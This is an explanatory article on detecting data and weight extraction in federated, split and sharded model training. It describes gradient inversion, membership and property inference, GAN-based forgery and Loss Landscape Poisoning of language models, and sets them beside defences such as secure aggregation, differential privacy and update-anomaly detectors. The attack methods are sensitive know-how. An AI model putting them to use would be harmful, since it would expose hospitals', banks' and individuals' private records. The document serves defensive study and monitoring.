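# Detecting unauthorised data extraction from distributed model training runs

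## Distributed training and who can see what

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many machines at once. The machines may be in a single company's data centre, or they may belong to hospitals, banks or phone owners who want a common model but will not hand over their records. Either way, the participants exchange information about the model as it learns, and that information depends on the training data. A participant can try to use what it receives to recover others' training data or facts about that data, or it can try to keep a copy of the model. Doing either without permission is extraction. The operator, meaning whoever runs the training infrastructure and coordinates the participants, is responsible for detecting it. How much the operator can detect depends heavily on how the run divides the work.

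### Parameters, gradients and rounds

A neural network consists of a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training a loss function scores each output, with a higher score for a worse one. The gradient is a second list, as long as the first, that gives for every parameter how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training moves each parameter a small step the other way and then repeats with a new batch of examples. With $w$ for the parameters, $b$ for the batch, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size (the learning rate), one step is

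$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

A gradient is computed from a batch of training data, and sometimes the link between the two is easy to see. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), the Google paper that introduced federated learning, gives an example in a footnote. If a model's input is a tally of the words in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the phone's owner typed. But a gradient looks nothing like a patient file or a text message, and for years people assumed that sharing one was safe. That assumption persists. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still says that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", a few pages after listing gradient leakage among the threats.

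McMahan and colleagues had phones in mind, where the data is private and the connection slow. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. In each round the operator sends the model out, a number of clients train it locally and return it, and the operator combines the results. (A client is a participant that trains on its own data or hardware and exchanges model information with the operator.) One round goes like this:

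1. The operator picks a random fraction of the clients, the set $S_t$, and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ splits its $n_k$ examples into batches of size $B$ and goes through all of them $E$ times, taking one gradient step per batch. That makes $E n_k / B$ steps.
3. The client sends back its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. It could equally send the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and this change is the client's update.
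4. The operator averages what comes back, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a UK government post, describes a consortium of banks that train a fraud detector together. Suppose there are three banks, with 1, 3 and 6 million transactions, and they return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for a single parameter. Each value is weighted by the bank's share of the transactions, so the new shared value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

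The smallest bank knows that it contributed 0.02 of the 0.44, so the other two contributed 0.42 between them. If it also knows the banks' relative sizes, it can divide 0.42 by the other two banks' combined weight, 0.9, to get their average value, about 0.47. It can't separate their two values by subtraction alone. In a consortium of two, however, the same calculation would give each bank the other's exact value for every parameter in the model.

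If each client treats its whole dataset as one batch and takes a single step, the update is one gradient times the learning rate. McMahan and colleagues call this special case FedSGD. Many demonstrations of leakage assume FedSGD or something close to it, because one gradient is more closely tied to the data than the result of many local steps.

### Four arrangements

In federated learning between organisations, every client holds a complete copy of the model and keeps its records on its own systems. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) describe how a client can calculate the combined update from all the other clients by saving the model each round, then subtracting the previous round's model and its own contribution. The central server's operator sees more, because it receives each update separately and knows who sent it.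 Some federations have no central server. In the peer-to-peer designs that Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) survey in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, each node averages its parameters with those of its neighbours, so it sees their individual models, which a central server would have combined before sharing.

Split learning divides the model between a client and a server. The client runs the first few layers on its own data and sends the intermediate results (activations) to the server, which runs the rest. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes two versions. In the two-part split, the client also sends the labels, and the server computes the loss and sends back the gradients for the client's layers. In the three-part split, the client keeps the last layers as well as the first, so the labels never leave the client, but this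 doubles the traffic. The difference matters a great deal for language models because the label for each word is the next word, so a server that receives the labels receives the text. Clients may also see something of each other. In the oldest form of split learning, they take turns training, and each passes its trained layers to the next.

Decentralised training with shards splits one large model across machines whose owners may not know each other. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline in which each participant holds one consecutive block of layers, receives activations from the block before and passes its own results to the block after. No participant holds the whole model, which matters commercially as well as technically, because contributors can charge for the model only if no participant can take a full copy. In other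 designs, someone does assemble the whole model. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) train each block on its own objective and average the updates for the same block into one assembled model, so whoever assembles it has a full copy. Their larger run over public internet addresses transferred 15.22 GB, so large transfers of model data are normal in such a system.

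In a single company's cluster, the "clients" are worker machines, and one owner holds the data, the code and the model. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) distinguishes two layouts. In the first, a parameter server collects gradients from all the workers and could reconstruct any worker's data. In the second, the machines exchange gradients with their neighbours, and each could reconstruct its neighbours' data. Inside one company, this matters mostly where some data has stricter access permissions than the training traffic, because someone who can already open the data files has no need to reconstruct them. The larger worry is an insider, meaning a person or compromised account with legitimate access to the operator's servers, code or weights.

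| Arrangement | A client sees | The operator sees | An insider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning between organisations | The full model each round it joins; its own data and update; by subtraction, the others' combined update | Each client's update and the full model, but no records | Whatever the operator's servers hold, including stored updates and old models, and the code that combines them |
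| Split learning | Its own data and layers; gradients at the cut; in some versions another client's layers | Activations from every client; most of the model; the labels too, in a two-part split | The same activations and layers, plus any logs of them |
| Decentralised training in shards | The parameters of its own block; activations and gradients from neighbouring blocks | Which node held which block and when; the full model only if the design assembles it | The assignment records, and any blocks that pass through the operator's servers |
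| One company's cluster | (A worker machine) its own batches, all or part of the model, and shared gradients | Data, gradients, parameters, code and logs | Anything their permissions cover, possibly all of it |

The table's columns overlap. For example, a bank's engineer is an insider at the bank but, from the consortium's perspective, part of a client. The table describes each arrangement without any added cryptography or noise.

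### What counts as extraction

Extraction differs from poisoning, which means sending manipulated data or updates to change what the shared model learns. Many of the checks built for federated learning look for updates that would damage the model, so they may miss someone who extracts data without harming the model. Attackers can also combine the two. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites research in which attackers poisoned the training data to make it easier to infer information about that data later.

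Querying a finished model is a separate kind of attack. NIST's taxonomy uses "model extraction" to mean querying a model offered as a service and working out its parameters or design from the answers, and the privacy part of that taxonomy covers only models already in use. CDEI also distinguishes attacks on the updates shared during training from attacks on the trained model. A query attack on a hosted model leaves a log of the queries, but a client in a federated run has the parameters on its own disk and can query them as often as it likes without anybody recording it.

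A person can extract as little as one fact, such as whether a particular record was in the training data. Working this out is called membership inference. Melis and colleagues had a participant test whether specific location profiles had been used to train a gender classifier. The participant identified every profile that had been used, and only about one in a hundred of its positive answers was wrong. If the training data covers patients with one disease, learning that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis.

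Property inference recovers a fact about all or part of the training data, often one unrelated to the model's task. When several participants trained a model to tell positive from negative healthcare reviews, Melis and colleagues could infer the medical specialty of the doctor under review with perfect accuracy. Inferences on image tasks became less accurate with more than about a dozen participants, but many reviews could still be traced to their authors with thirty.

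Reconstruction attacks recover the training records themselves. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an ordinary client recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences word for word.

Weight theft means taking the model instead of the data. The simplest case is an engineer who copies a checkpoint, a saved set of the parameters, to a private account. In a sharded run, a participant can steal the model by leaving and rejoining under new names until it has held every block. Long and colleagues calculate that even a small participant could manage this over a long enough run, which is why they keep altering the blocks so that pieces from different times do not fit together. The idea hardly applies to clients in ordinary federated learning, because the operator sends each of them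 the full model every round and the only question is what they may do with it.

### Gradient inversion

Gradient inversion means reconstructing training examples from the gradients or updates computed on them. Zhu and colleagues turned ordinary training around. Normally the data stays fixed and the parameters move. Their attacker, who knows the parameters $w$ and has seen a gradient $g$, invents a random input $x'$ and label $y'$, computes the gradient that this dummy pair would produce, and then adjusts the dummy pair until the two gradients match:

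$$(x^*, y^*) = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \nabla_w\, \ell\big(F(x'; w),\, y'\big) - g \right\|^2$$

Here $F$ is the model. If only one input could have produced $g$, a perfect match recovers that input. In one test, the attack started with random word fragments and after thirty iterations had reproduced a sentence from a conference website nearly word for word. The image tests used conditions that helped the attack. The method requires a loss that is smooth enough to differentiate twice, so Zhu and colleagues replaced the parts of the network that were not, and they used untrained networks with random parameters.

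People have usually relied on averaging to protect training data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains that a gradient from a large batch mixes many images, which weakens the link between any one image and the update. In that paper's tests, extra information about where things sit in a picture greatly improved reconstruction at batch sizes of one and four, but helped much less at sixteen and thirty-two. But averaging is becoming less reliable as protection. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, solve for the data directly instead of searching for it, and recover 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. Their attacker only observes a single round of honest training.

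Shrikanth and colleagues go after the averaging across clients. With $c$ clients and equal weights, the client's subtraction gives

$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c - 1}$$

where $G$ is the average gradient, which any client can compute from two successive models and the learning rate, and $R$ is the average over everyone else. They identify a few sentences in $R$, subtract the gradients those sentences would have caused, and look again at what is left. Every sentence the method accepted was genuine.

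Both 2026 attacks work on rounds in which each client contributes one plain gradient, which is FedSGD even where Shrikanth and colleagues call it federated averaging. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a similar limit. Nearly all its tests use a single example and a single local step, the best conditions for an attacker, so they give an upper bound on leakage rather than an estimate of the typical case. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that many local steps reduce what an update reveals, but show that they could still tell when a certain person's photos were in the training data. An operator should probably treat reconstruction as a real threat in any run with one step per round, and as an uncertain one elsewhere. Smaller inferences, like the one about photos, remain possible in both cases.

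### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Two protections recur in this subject, and they guard different things. The first, secure aggregation, is cryptography that lets the operator see the sum of the updates but no single update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) is an early proposal. In the example of the three banks, the small bank and the middle one secretly agree on a random number, say 5. The small bank adds it to its contribution and sends 5.02 instead of 0.02, and the middle bank subtracts it and sends −4.88 instead of 0.12. Each number alone is meaningless to the operator, but the sum is still 0.14. In a real protocol, every pair of clients does this for every parameter.

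Secure aggregation protects clients from a prying operator or an insider on the operator's servers. It does not protect clients from each other in the same way, because a client can subtract one version of the shared model from the next to get the total update, which secure aggregation does not hide. It also hides the individual updates that an operator would want to monitor.

Differential privacy limits what anybody can learn about one record from the result, however they look at it. During training the usual method is to clip each example's gradient to a maximum size and then add random noise. Formally, let $M$ be the training procedure, with its randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes $S$,

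$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Including your record can make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether your record was included. Values used in practice can be much larger. NIST cites the 2020 US census release, where $\varepsilon$ was 19.61 and the factor was roughly 330 million. A guarantee that loose rules out very little in theory. The actual protection may be much stronger because the analysis assumes the worst case, and NIST recommends testing it by experiment.

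Adding noise to gradients reduces the model's accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001, their image classifier's accuracy fell only from 76.3% to 73.3%, but the noise didn't stop the attack. A variance of 0.01 stopped it but lowered accuracy to 45.3%. They didn't use the clipping and accounting of a proper scheme, so these results are only a rough guide to the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

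Melis and colleagues also point out that using differential privacy to protect single records does not hide a property that many records share. Protecting each participant's whole dataset would hide it, but the method they tried is meant for thousands of participants, and the model failed to learn with their small groups. Differential privacy also does not prevent theft of the model, because it protects the training data and not the weights.

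Because prevention leaves gaps, the operator also has to watch for extraction. A passive client, which follows the protocol exactly and only studies what it receives, is hard to detect because it sends the same updates as an honest client and can run its gradient inversion months later on its own hardware. An active client alters its data, its model copy or its updates to extract more, so it has to send something different. An insider who copies a checkpoint changes no update but has to read files and move data. Detection therefore depends on whether the act of extraction changes something the operator can measure.

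## Ways data is extracted during training and the traces they leave

Some extraction methods leave the operator nothing to measure, and these can be among the most damaging. A passive client can recover whole sentences from other clients' records, or detect that a competitor has changed its production, while sending exactly the messages an honest client would send. Active clients leave more traces because they interfere with the training, but the interference may barely change the metrics operators usually monitor.

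### Why a passive client's messages look normal

What an honest client $k$ sends back in round $t$ depends only on the model $w_t$, its own dataset $D_k$ and some randomness $r_t$, such as the order of the batches:

$$m_t = \text{Train}(w_t, D_k, r_t)$$

A passive client produces its message in the same way. Its extraction is a second calculation, on the models it has received so far, and the result never goes into $m_t$. Both clients' messages therefore follow the same probability distribution, and for any alarm that depends only on the messages,

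$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{passive client}] = \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest client}]$$

An alarm that goes off for one honest client in a hundred will also go off for one passive client in a hundred, no matter how many messages the operator collects or which test it uses. Researchers often call passive clients "semi-honest" or "honest-but-curious"; *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the second term. An active client's extraction does change $m_t$, so the alarm can go off at different rates for active and honest clients. The difference depends on what the client changes and whether the operator can see individual updates.

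The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues on other clients' sentences is passive in this sense. It took between 34 and 69 seconds on one graphics card for a round containing 32 short sentences. The attacking client recovers a smaller share of the sentences when the round combines more of them. It recovered 78% when there were 128 sentences, a little over 40% when there were 512, and almost none at the largest sizes.

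The full method also relies on a layer design found in the Pythia and GPT-J model families. On GPT-2, which lacks it, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences as genuine, but only 38 were exact. Adding noise to the shared gradient cut recovery from 100 of 128 sentences to none at every noise level tried, while clipping alone made no difference. An operator can therefore use noise to block this attack without having to detect it.

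### Prompting the shared model

A client can also look for other clients' data without using gradients. Language models memorise pieces of their training text, and a client can prompt its own copy of the model to reproduce them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, tested this in a simulated federation of five clients, such as several courts might form. The clients fine-tuned a shared model on Chinese legal documents for ten rounds. One client then prompted the shared model with the words that come just before names, addresses and other personal details in its own files. It ran each of its 71,006 prompts 15 times. Hu and colleagues counted only details that occurred in one chosen victim's files and nowhere in the client's own, which left 8,870 to find.

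Across five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the client recovered between 20% and 31% of these details, most often addresses, birthdays and names. It recovered no medication records, partly because the test required an exact match and such entries are long. With about three million prompts, the best rate rose to 56.6%, but this took some 45 million queries that the operator would not see, or roughly 9,000 for each detail found.

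Hu and colleagues also ran the same attack on the original models, before federated training. For one of them, Baichuan2, the training seems to have added almost nothing. The attack extracted 2,568 of the victim's details from the trained model and 2,566 from the original. It extracted 407 details only from the trained model and 405 only from the original, so random variation could account for the whole difference. For another model, Qwen1, the training made more difference, with 682 details gained and 518 lost.

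The scoring is also lenient. A detail counts as recovered if any output starts with it, even if the prompt was about someone else, and in more than a million tries some birthdays and common names will match by chance. When Hu and colleagues replaced the labelled details with asterisks and trained again, the client's success rate fell only from 22.9% to 22.7%. They attributed this to gaps in the labelling and to the models' original training data, which probably included some of the same public court documents.

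To deal with the second problem, they tested two models that they say had no Chinese legal documents in their original training data. These reached 23% and 26% after a single round. Without scores from before that round, it is hard to tell how much of this is memorisation and how much is chance. The experiment shows how easily a client can search its own copy of the model, but it is weak evidence of how much private data federated training added to it.

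### Comparing one round with the next

*Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracks data leakage throughout training, which makes it easier to separate from what the model had already learned before training began. Four clients trained Llama models of 1 to 13 billion parameters for 60 rounds on emails from the energy company Enron, using each email only once. After every round, the attacker gave the shared model the first four-fifths of each of 100 training emails and had it generate the rest.

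The models reproduced few email endings nearly word for word. The 8-billion-parameter model did so for 0.4% of endings in the first ten rounds and 1.5% in the last ten. In those last ten rounds, the largest model reached 2.0% and the smallest 1.0%. The test also favours the attacker by assuming they already have most of the email.

However, an ending with the wrong wording can still reveal a phone number. Guo and colleagues took the best 30% of the 8-billion-parameter model's reconstructions and checked the names, dates, phone numbers, email addresses and web links by hand. Of these, 14 of 84 (17%) were correct after the third round and 44 of 118 (37%) after the sixtieth. The model's earlier knowledge can't easily explain that rise.

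The client can extract even more data if it keeps the previous round's model. When a word has become more likely since the last round, somebody's data probably contained it, so the client can favour such words as it generates text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the leakage score by 13.4%. Differential privacy reduced the leakage but raised the training loss, and Guo and colleagues found no setting that avoided this trade-off.

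A history of saved models also helps with membership inference. Over many rounds, the model's loss on a record it trains on changes differently from its loss on other records, and Bai and colleagues found that the gap widened markedly after about 60 rounds. Protecting only the final model is therefore not enough, because the client has all the earlier ones. Protecting only some clients can backfire. In one test by Bai and colleagues, a defence made the protected records harder to distinguish from records outside the federation, but easier to distinguish from those of clients that didn't use the defence.

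A sensitive fact can lie in the overall makeup of a dataset rather than in any single record. *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue* (Brunner and Montuoro, 2024) considers competing manufacturers that train a common model to predict defective parts. A company that starts making a new component may produce more defects at first, which changes the share of defective parts in its data. A competitor that detects the change learns something about the timing of the new product.

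In Brunner and Montuoro's attack, a client saves the shared model each round, tries to remove its own contribution, and checks how closely the latest change to the model resembles the previous one. The client has no reason to send anything unusual, because everything it needs arrives with the next model. They tested this with two to ten clients on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and census records. Partway through, they shifted the data of one or more other clients, for example from about half even and half odd digits to 70% even and 30% odd. The shift did not show in the model's loss on held-back data, which is what people normally check, but the attacker's comparison between rounds jumped one round after it.

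The experiments were small. The largest network had 1.2 million parameters, and in the ten-client test three clients shifted at once, which makes the change easier to spot. With more than two clients, the combined model doesn't directly reveal whose data changed, although Brunner and Montuoro argue that a hint of change among competitors may be valuable enough. They don't expect the attack to work with thousands of clients. They suggest that noise might protect smaller groups but did not test this.

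### Using the shared model to train a forger

Clients have known for years that they can learn more by influencing the training. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) built an attack on the generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into fake examples, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an example is real:

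$$\min_{G} \max_{D} \; \sum_i \log D(x_i) + \sum_j \log\big(1 - D(G(z_j))\big)$$

The discriminator is trained to maximise the total by accepting the real examples $x_i$ and rejecting the fakes, while the generator is trained to minimise it by producing fakes that the discriminator accepts. Only the first sum requires real examples, and in a federation the shared model has already learned what each class looks like from other clients' examples. A client can therefore use that model as its discriminator and, for example, train a generator to produce images that the model accepts as a particular person's face, without ever seeing a photograph of that person.

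So far, the attacking client could be passive. It becomes active when it adds its fakes to its own training data under a false label. The victim's local model then has to learn finer distinctions to separate the real class from a close imitation, and the attacker receives what it learned through the next shared model.

This client looks compliant to the other participants because it takes its turn, sends the agreed number of parameters and adds any noise the protocol requires. But its updates come partly from fake examples with false labels, so they differ from those its real data would have produced. The client would pass a check that it followed the procedure, but a check on the content of its updates might reveal the attack.

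The attack recovers typical members of a class, not particular records. Hitaj and colleagues tested it on small greyscale images of handwritten digits and on 400 photographs of 40 people. The face data suits the attack because when a class contains only one person, a typical member is a portrait of that person. With a broader class, the result may or may not be harmless. Hitaj and colleagues note that if a victim's data consists of cancer patients' records, the generator would produce records of nonexistent patients who all have cancer.

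This is also why they consider record-level differential privacy the wrong protection here. The generator doesn't depend on any particular record and needs only a model that recognises the class. They stress that their attack doesn't break differential privacy's mathematical guarantee.

### Loss Landscape Poisoning

A more recent active attack goes after exact secrets, and leaves the shared model working almost as well as before. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, start from the link between a language model's loss and what it is likely to write. If $x$ is the beginning of a text and $s$ a possible continuation, then

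$$P(s \mid x) = e^{-\mathcal{L}(s \mid x)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on that continuation. A loss of 2.66 corresponds to a probability of 0.07, and a loss of 0.08 to a probability of 0.92. Those were the probabilities that a small model gave to one person's Social Security number before and after the attack, in a first test without a federation.

The malicious client knows what kind of record another client holds and the text around the number in it, but not the number itself. It trains its copy of the model to treat other numbers in that position as unlikely, which raises their loss. Meanwhile, the honest client trains on the real record, which lowers the loss on the true number. Once the operator averages the updates, the true number has low loss while the alternatives have high loss, and the model has in effect memorised that number. The malicious client can then prompt the shared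 model for it.

In the federated experiment, ten clients with 10,000 training samples each took part in 80 rounds of federated averaging. One was malicious, and its data consisted entirely of poisoned samples aimed at 100 secrets that other clients held. Al Mamun and colleagues counted a secret as strongly extracted if the model gave it a probability above one half. Across nine language models of 82 million to 13 billion parameters, the share rose from between 0% and 7% without the attack to between 83% and 100% with it. The probability of seeing the secret at least once in $N$ tries is

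$$1 - \big(1 - P(s \mid x)\big)^N$$

so at a probability of one half, two tries succeed three times out of four. In a similar test with models that read images as well as text, using medical forms and 50 rounds, extraction rates reached between 86% and 100%.

An operator monitoring the model's quality would have seen little change. For eight of the nine language models, the average score across six standard benchmarks moved by no more than 0.006. The exception, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, fell from 0.528 to 0.490. An operator might notice that drop but couldn't use it to identify the client responsible.

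The experiment gives the attacker some advantages. The secrets are synthetic, and the malicious client knows the wording that leads up to them. In a real federation, it might have to guess that wording or work out which people appear in another client's records. The wording may not be hard to guess, though, if the clients all fill in the same standard form.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested differential privacy on a single secret in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, again without a federation. Differential privacy stopped the model from writing out the secret at every noise level they tried. They then looked for the secret indirectly, ranking candidate numbers by the shape of the loss around each one, and concluded that differential privacy as commonly used doesn't defend against this attack.

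The results don't fully support that conclusion. The true number ranked first only at the two lowest noise levels, where $\varepsilon$ was infinite, meaning there was no privacy guarantee. It ranked in the top 50 at $\varepsilon = 500$, and between 51st and 100th at $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 100$. Poisoning still leaked some information at these settings, because without it the true number never reached the top 100 at any noise level. The protection also made the model much worse at predicting text. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the poisoned model's loss on held-out text was 4.81, compared with 0.71 at the lowest noise level, so an operator who needs a useful model may well be tempted to choose a setting with no privacy guarantee.

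The clearest trace is in the malicious client's updates. Al Mamun and colleagues tested four existing defences against poisoning, with GPT-2 Small as the shared model and one malicious client among ten. Two defences missed the malicious client. One of these keeps the updates that lie closest together, and it discarded honest updates instead. A third caught the malicious client but also rejected several honest ones. The fourth, AlignIns, compares the direction of each update with that of the combined update, and it caught the malicious client without rejecting any others. AlignIns needs access to individual updates, so it would not work unchanged under secure aggregation.

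Al Mamun and colleagues also built a version in which the attacker only contributes doctored records, and the victim trains on them as usual. Outside a federation, this version strongly extracted between 54% and 100% of the secrets, depending on the language model. A client that used such records in a federated run could carry out every training step correctly, so an operator who checked only its calculations would find nothing wrong.

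### Where the traces appear

An active client can also be "maliciously curious", distorting its updates so that the next shared model reveals more about other clients' records. Some traces appear outside the updates. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an audit in which a client that has altered its copy of the model returns the wrong checksum, and a client that runs membership tests during the round takes measurably longer to answer.

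When an operator or insider extracts the data, the clients may be the ones who notice. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that when the server sends out a manipulated model, the model's accuracy on a client's own data can collapse. Tampered training code and copied weights leave traces in the operator's own systems.

| Kind of extraction | What changes in updates, losses, timing or traffic | Who could see it |
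|---|---|---|
| Passive client reconstructs records from successive models | Nothing | Only someone with access to the client's machines |
| Passive client prompts its own copy of the model | Nothing; the queries stay on the client's machines | Only someone with access to those machines |
| Passive client compares saved models to infer membership or a shift in others' data | Nothing; old models accumulate on the client's disk | Only someone with access to that disk |
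| Client runs membership tests during a round | Timing: its answer arrives late | The operator, if it times the answers |
| Client trains a generator against the shared model and adds the fakes to its data | Updates: they partly reflect fake examples with false labels | The operator, if it sees individual updates |
| Client uses Loss Landscape Poisoning | Updates: an unusual direction; benchmark scores barely move | The operator, if it sees individual updates |
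| Client alters its copy of the model | Audit answers: the checksum is wrong | The operator, if it runs the audit |
| Operator or insider sends out an altered model | Losses and accuracy: performance on clients' own data can collapse | The clients |
| Insider tampers with the training code | The code differs from the approved version; updates may change too | Anyone who can compare the two versions |
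| Insider copies the weights | Traffic: someone reads large files and moves them | The operator's security staff |

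## Anomaly detection on model updates and losses

An operator that receives each client's update separately can look for updates that are unusual compared with those from other clients or with the same client's earlier ones. Researchers developed this kind of monitoring to stop clients from damaging the shared model (poisoning), so good results there may not carry over to data extraction.

### Comparing clients within a round

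Write $\Delta_k$ for client $k$'s update and $\Delta_k[r]$ for its change to parameter $r$. The simplest score is the update's norm, or length:

$$\|\Delta_k\| = \sqrt{\sum_r \Delta_k[r]^2}$$

A client that scales up its update to dominate the average will have a large norm. But a client can also reverse the sign of every number in its update, which pushes the model the wrong way without changing the norm. Cosine similarity reveals the reversal because it compares directions and ignores length:

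$$\cos(\Delta_k, c) = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot c}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|c\|}$$

Here $c$ is a reference update, such as the average or the median of all the clients' updates. The result is 1 if a client's update points in the same direction as $c$ and −1 if it points in the opposite direction.

A third score measures distance from the median. For each parameter, the server finds the median $m[r]$ of the clients' values and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. A few extreme clients can't distort either number much. The client's score is its own typical distance, counted in MADs:

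$$\delta_k = \operatorname{median}_r \left| \frac{\Delta_k[r] - m[r]}{\text{MAD}[r]} \right|$$

Suppose five clients train a model with two parameters. Client 4 is honest but has far more data than the others, so it takes more steps and its update is larger. Client 5 has reversed its update. For each parameter, the median update across clients is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.2.

| Client | Update | Norm | Cosine with the median | Distance from the median | Forecast from its past | Forecast error |
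|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 | (1.0, 0.9) | 0.10 |
| 2 | (0.8, 1.2) | 1.44 | 0.98 | 1 | (0.9, 1.2) | 0.10 |
| 3 | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.44 | 0.98 | 1 | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.10 |
| 4 | (3.0, 3.0) | 4.24 | 1.00 | 10 | (2.9, 3.0) | 0.10 |
| 5 | (−1.0, −1.0) | 1.41 | −1.00 | 10 | (1.0, 1.0) | 2.83 |

The norm flags client 4, which is honest, and misses client 5. Cosine similarity classifies both correctly. The distance from the median gives clients 4 and 5 the same score, so an operator using only that score would have to treat them alike. Client 1 looks the most normal, but it could be passively reconstructing the other clients' records.

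*FedLNS* (Li, Park et al., 2026) applies the median score to language models. To avoid comparing billions of parameters, it compares only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network and have relatively few parameters. The server keeps the latest changes from every client it has seen and calculates the medians from these. It then tests whether the current round's clients form one group or two. If there are two, it keeps the group closer to the median; otherwise it keeps all the clients.

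The test used 200 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. The malicious clients trained on wrong words in place of the correct ones. When 40% of the clients were malicious, the screened models predicted held-out text better than models protected by any of six other defences. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell by up to 18.57%. The threat model excludes clients that imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers.

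### Earlier detectors based on autoencoders

Some earlier detectors learned from examples what a normal update looks like. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. It does this well only for inputs that resemble its training examples. If $w_k$ is the client's returned model and $\tilde{w}_k$ is the rebuilt version, the reconstruction error and the anomaly score are

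$$\text{Err}_k = \|w_k - \tilde{w}_k\|^2, \qquad A_k = \frac{1 + \text{Err}_k}{1 + \min_j \text{Err}_j}$$

The server then reduces each client's share of the average according to its score:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-L}}$$

They set $L$ to 2. Suppose five clients have equal amounts of data, four have an error of 0.1, and the fifth has an error of 2.3. The fifth client's anomaly score is then 3.3/1.1 = 3, and its share of the average falls from 20% to 2.7%.

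A year later, in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tested how well such a detector identifies the clients responsible. They used a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose codes include some randomness, on two datasets of handwriting images and one of tweets. The malicious clients reversed their updates, added noise to them or planted a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. The detector's F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged clients that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious clients that are flagged), ranged from 0.87 to 1.00.

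These results come from favourable conditions, because the detector learned from models trained on the same datasets' test data. It also flags every client whose error is above the round's average, so unless all the errors are equal, it will flag someone even when everyone is honest. A flag would therefore be a poor basis for accusing a client of theft, but a false one does little harm if the only consequence is leaving out an update. Li, Cheng and colleagues found that the model lost almost no accuracy when all the clients were honest.

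### Comparing a client with its own past

Client 4's update is unusual for the group but normal for client 4. An operator can allow for this by forecasting what each client will send, as in the last two columns of the table. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, call their version of this FLANDERS. The server arranges the models that clients return in round $t$ as the columns of a matrix $\Theta_t$ and predicts that matrix from the previous one:

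$$\hat{\Theta}_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}B, \qquad s_k = \|\theta_k - \hat{\theta}_k\|$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the parameters depend on each other from round to round, and $B$ does the same for the clients. The score $s_k$ is the distance between the model $\theta_k$ that client $k$ sent and the forecast for that model. The server regularly re-estimates $A$ and $B$ from recent rounds, first replacing any model it has flagged so that malicious clients don't distort the estimates. If a client has no recent history, the server instead measures the distance between the client's model and the current shared model.

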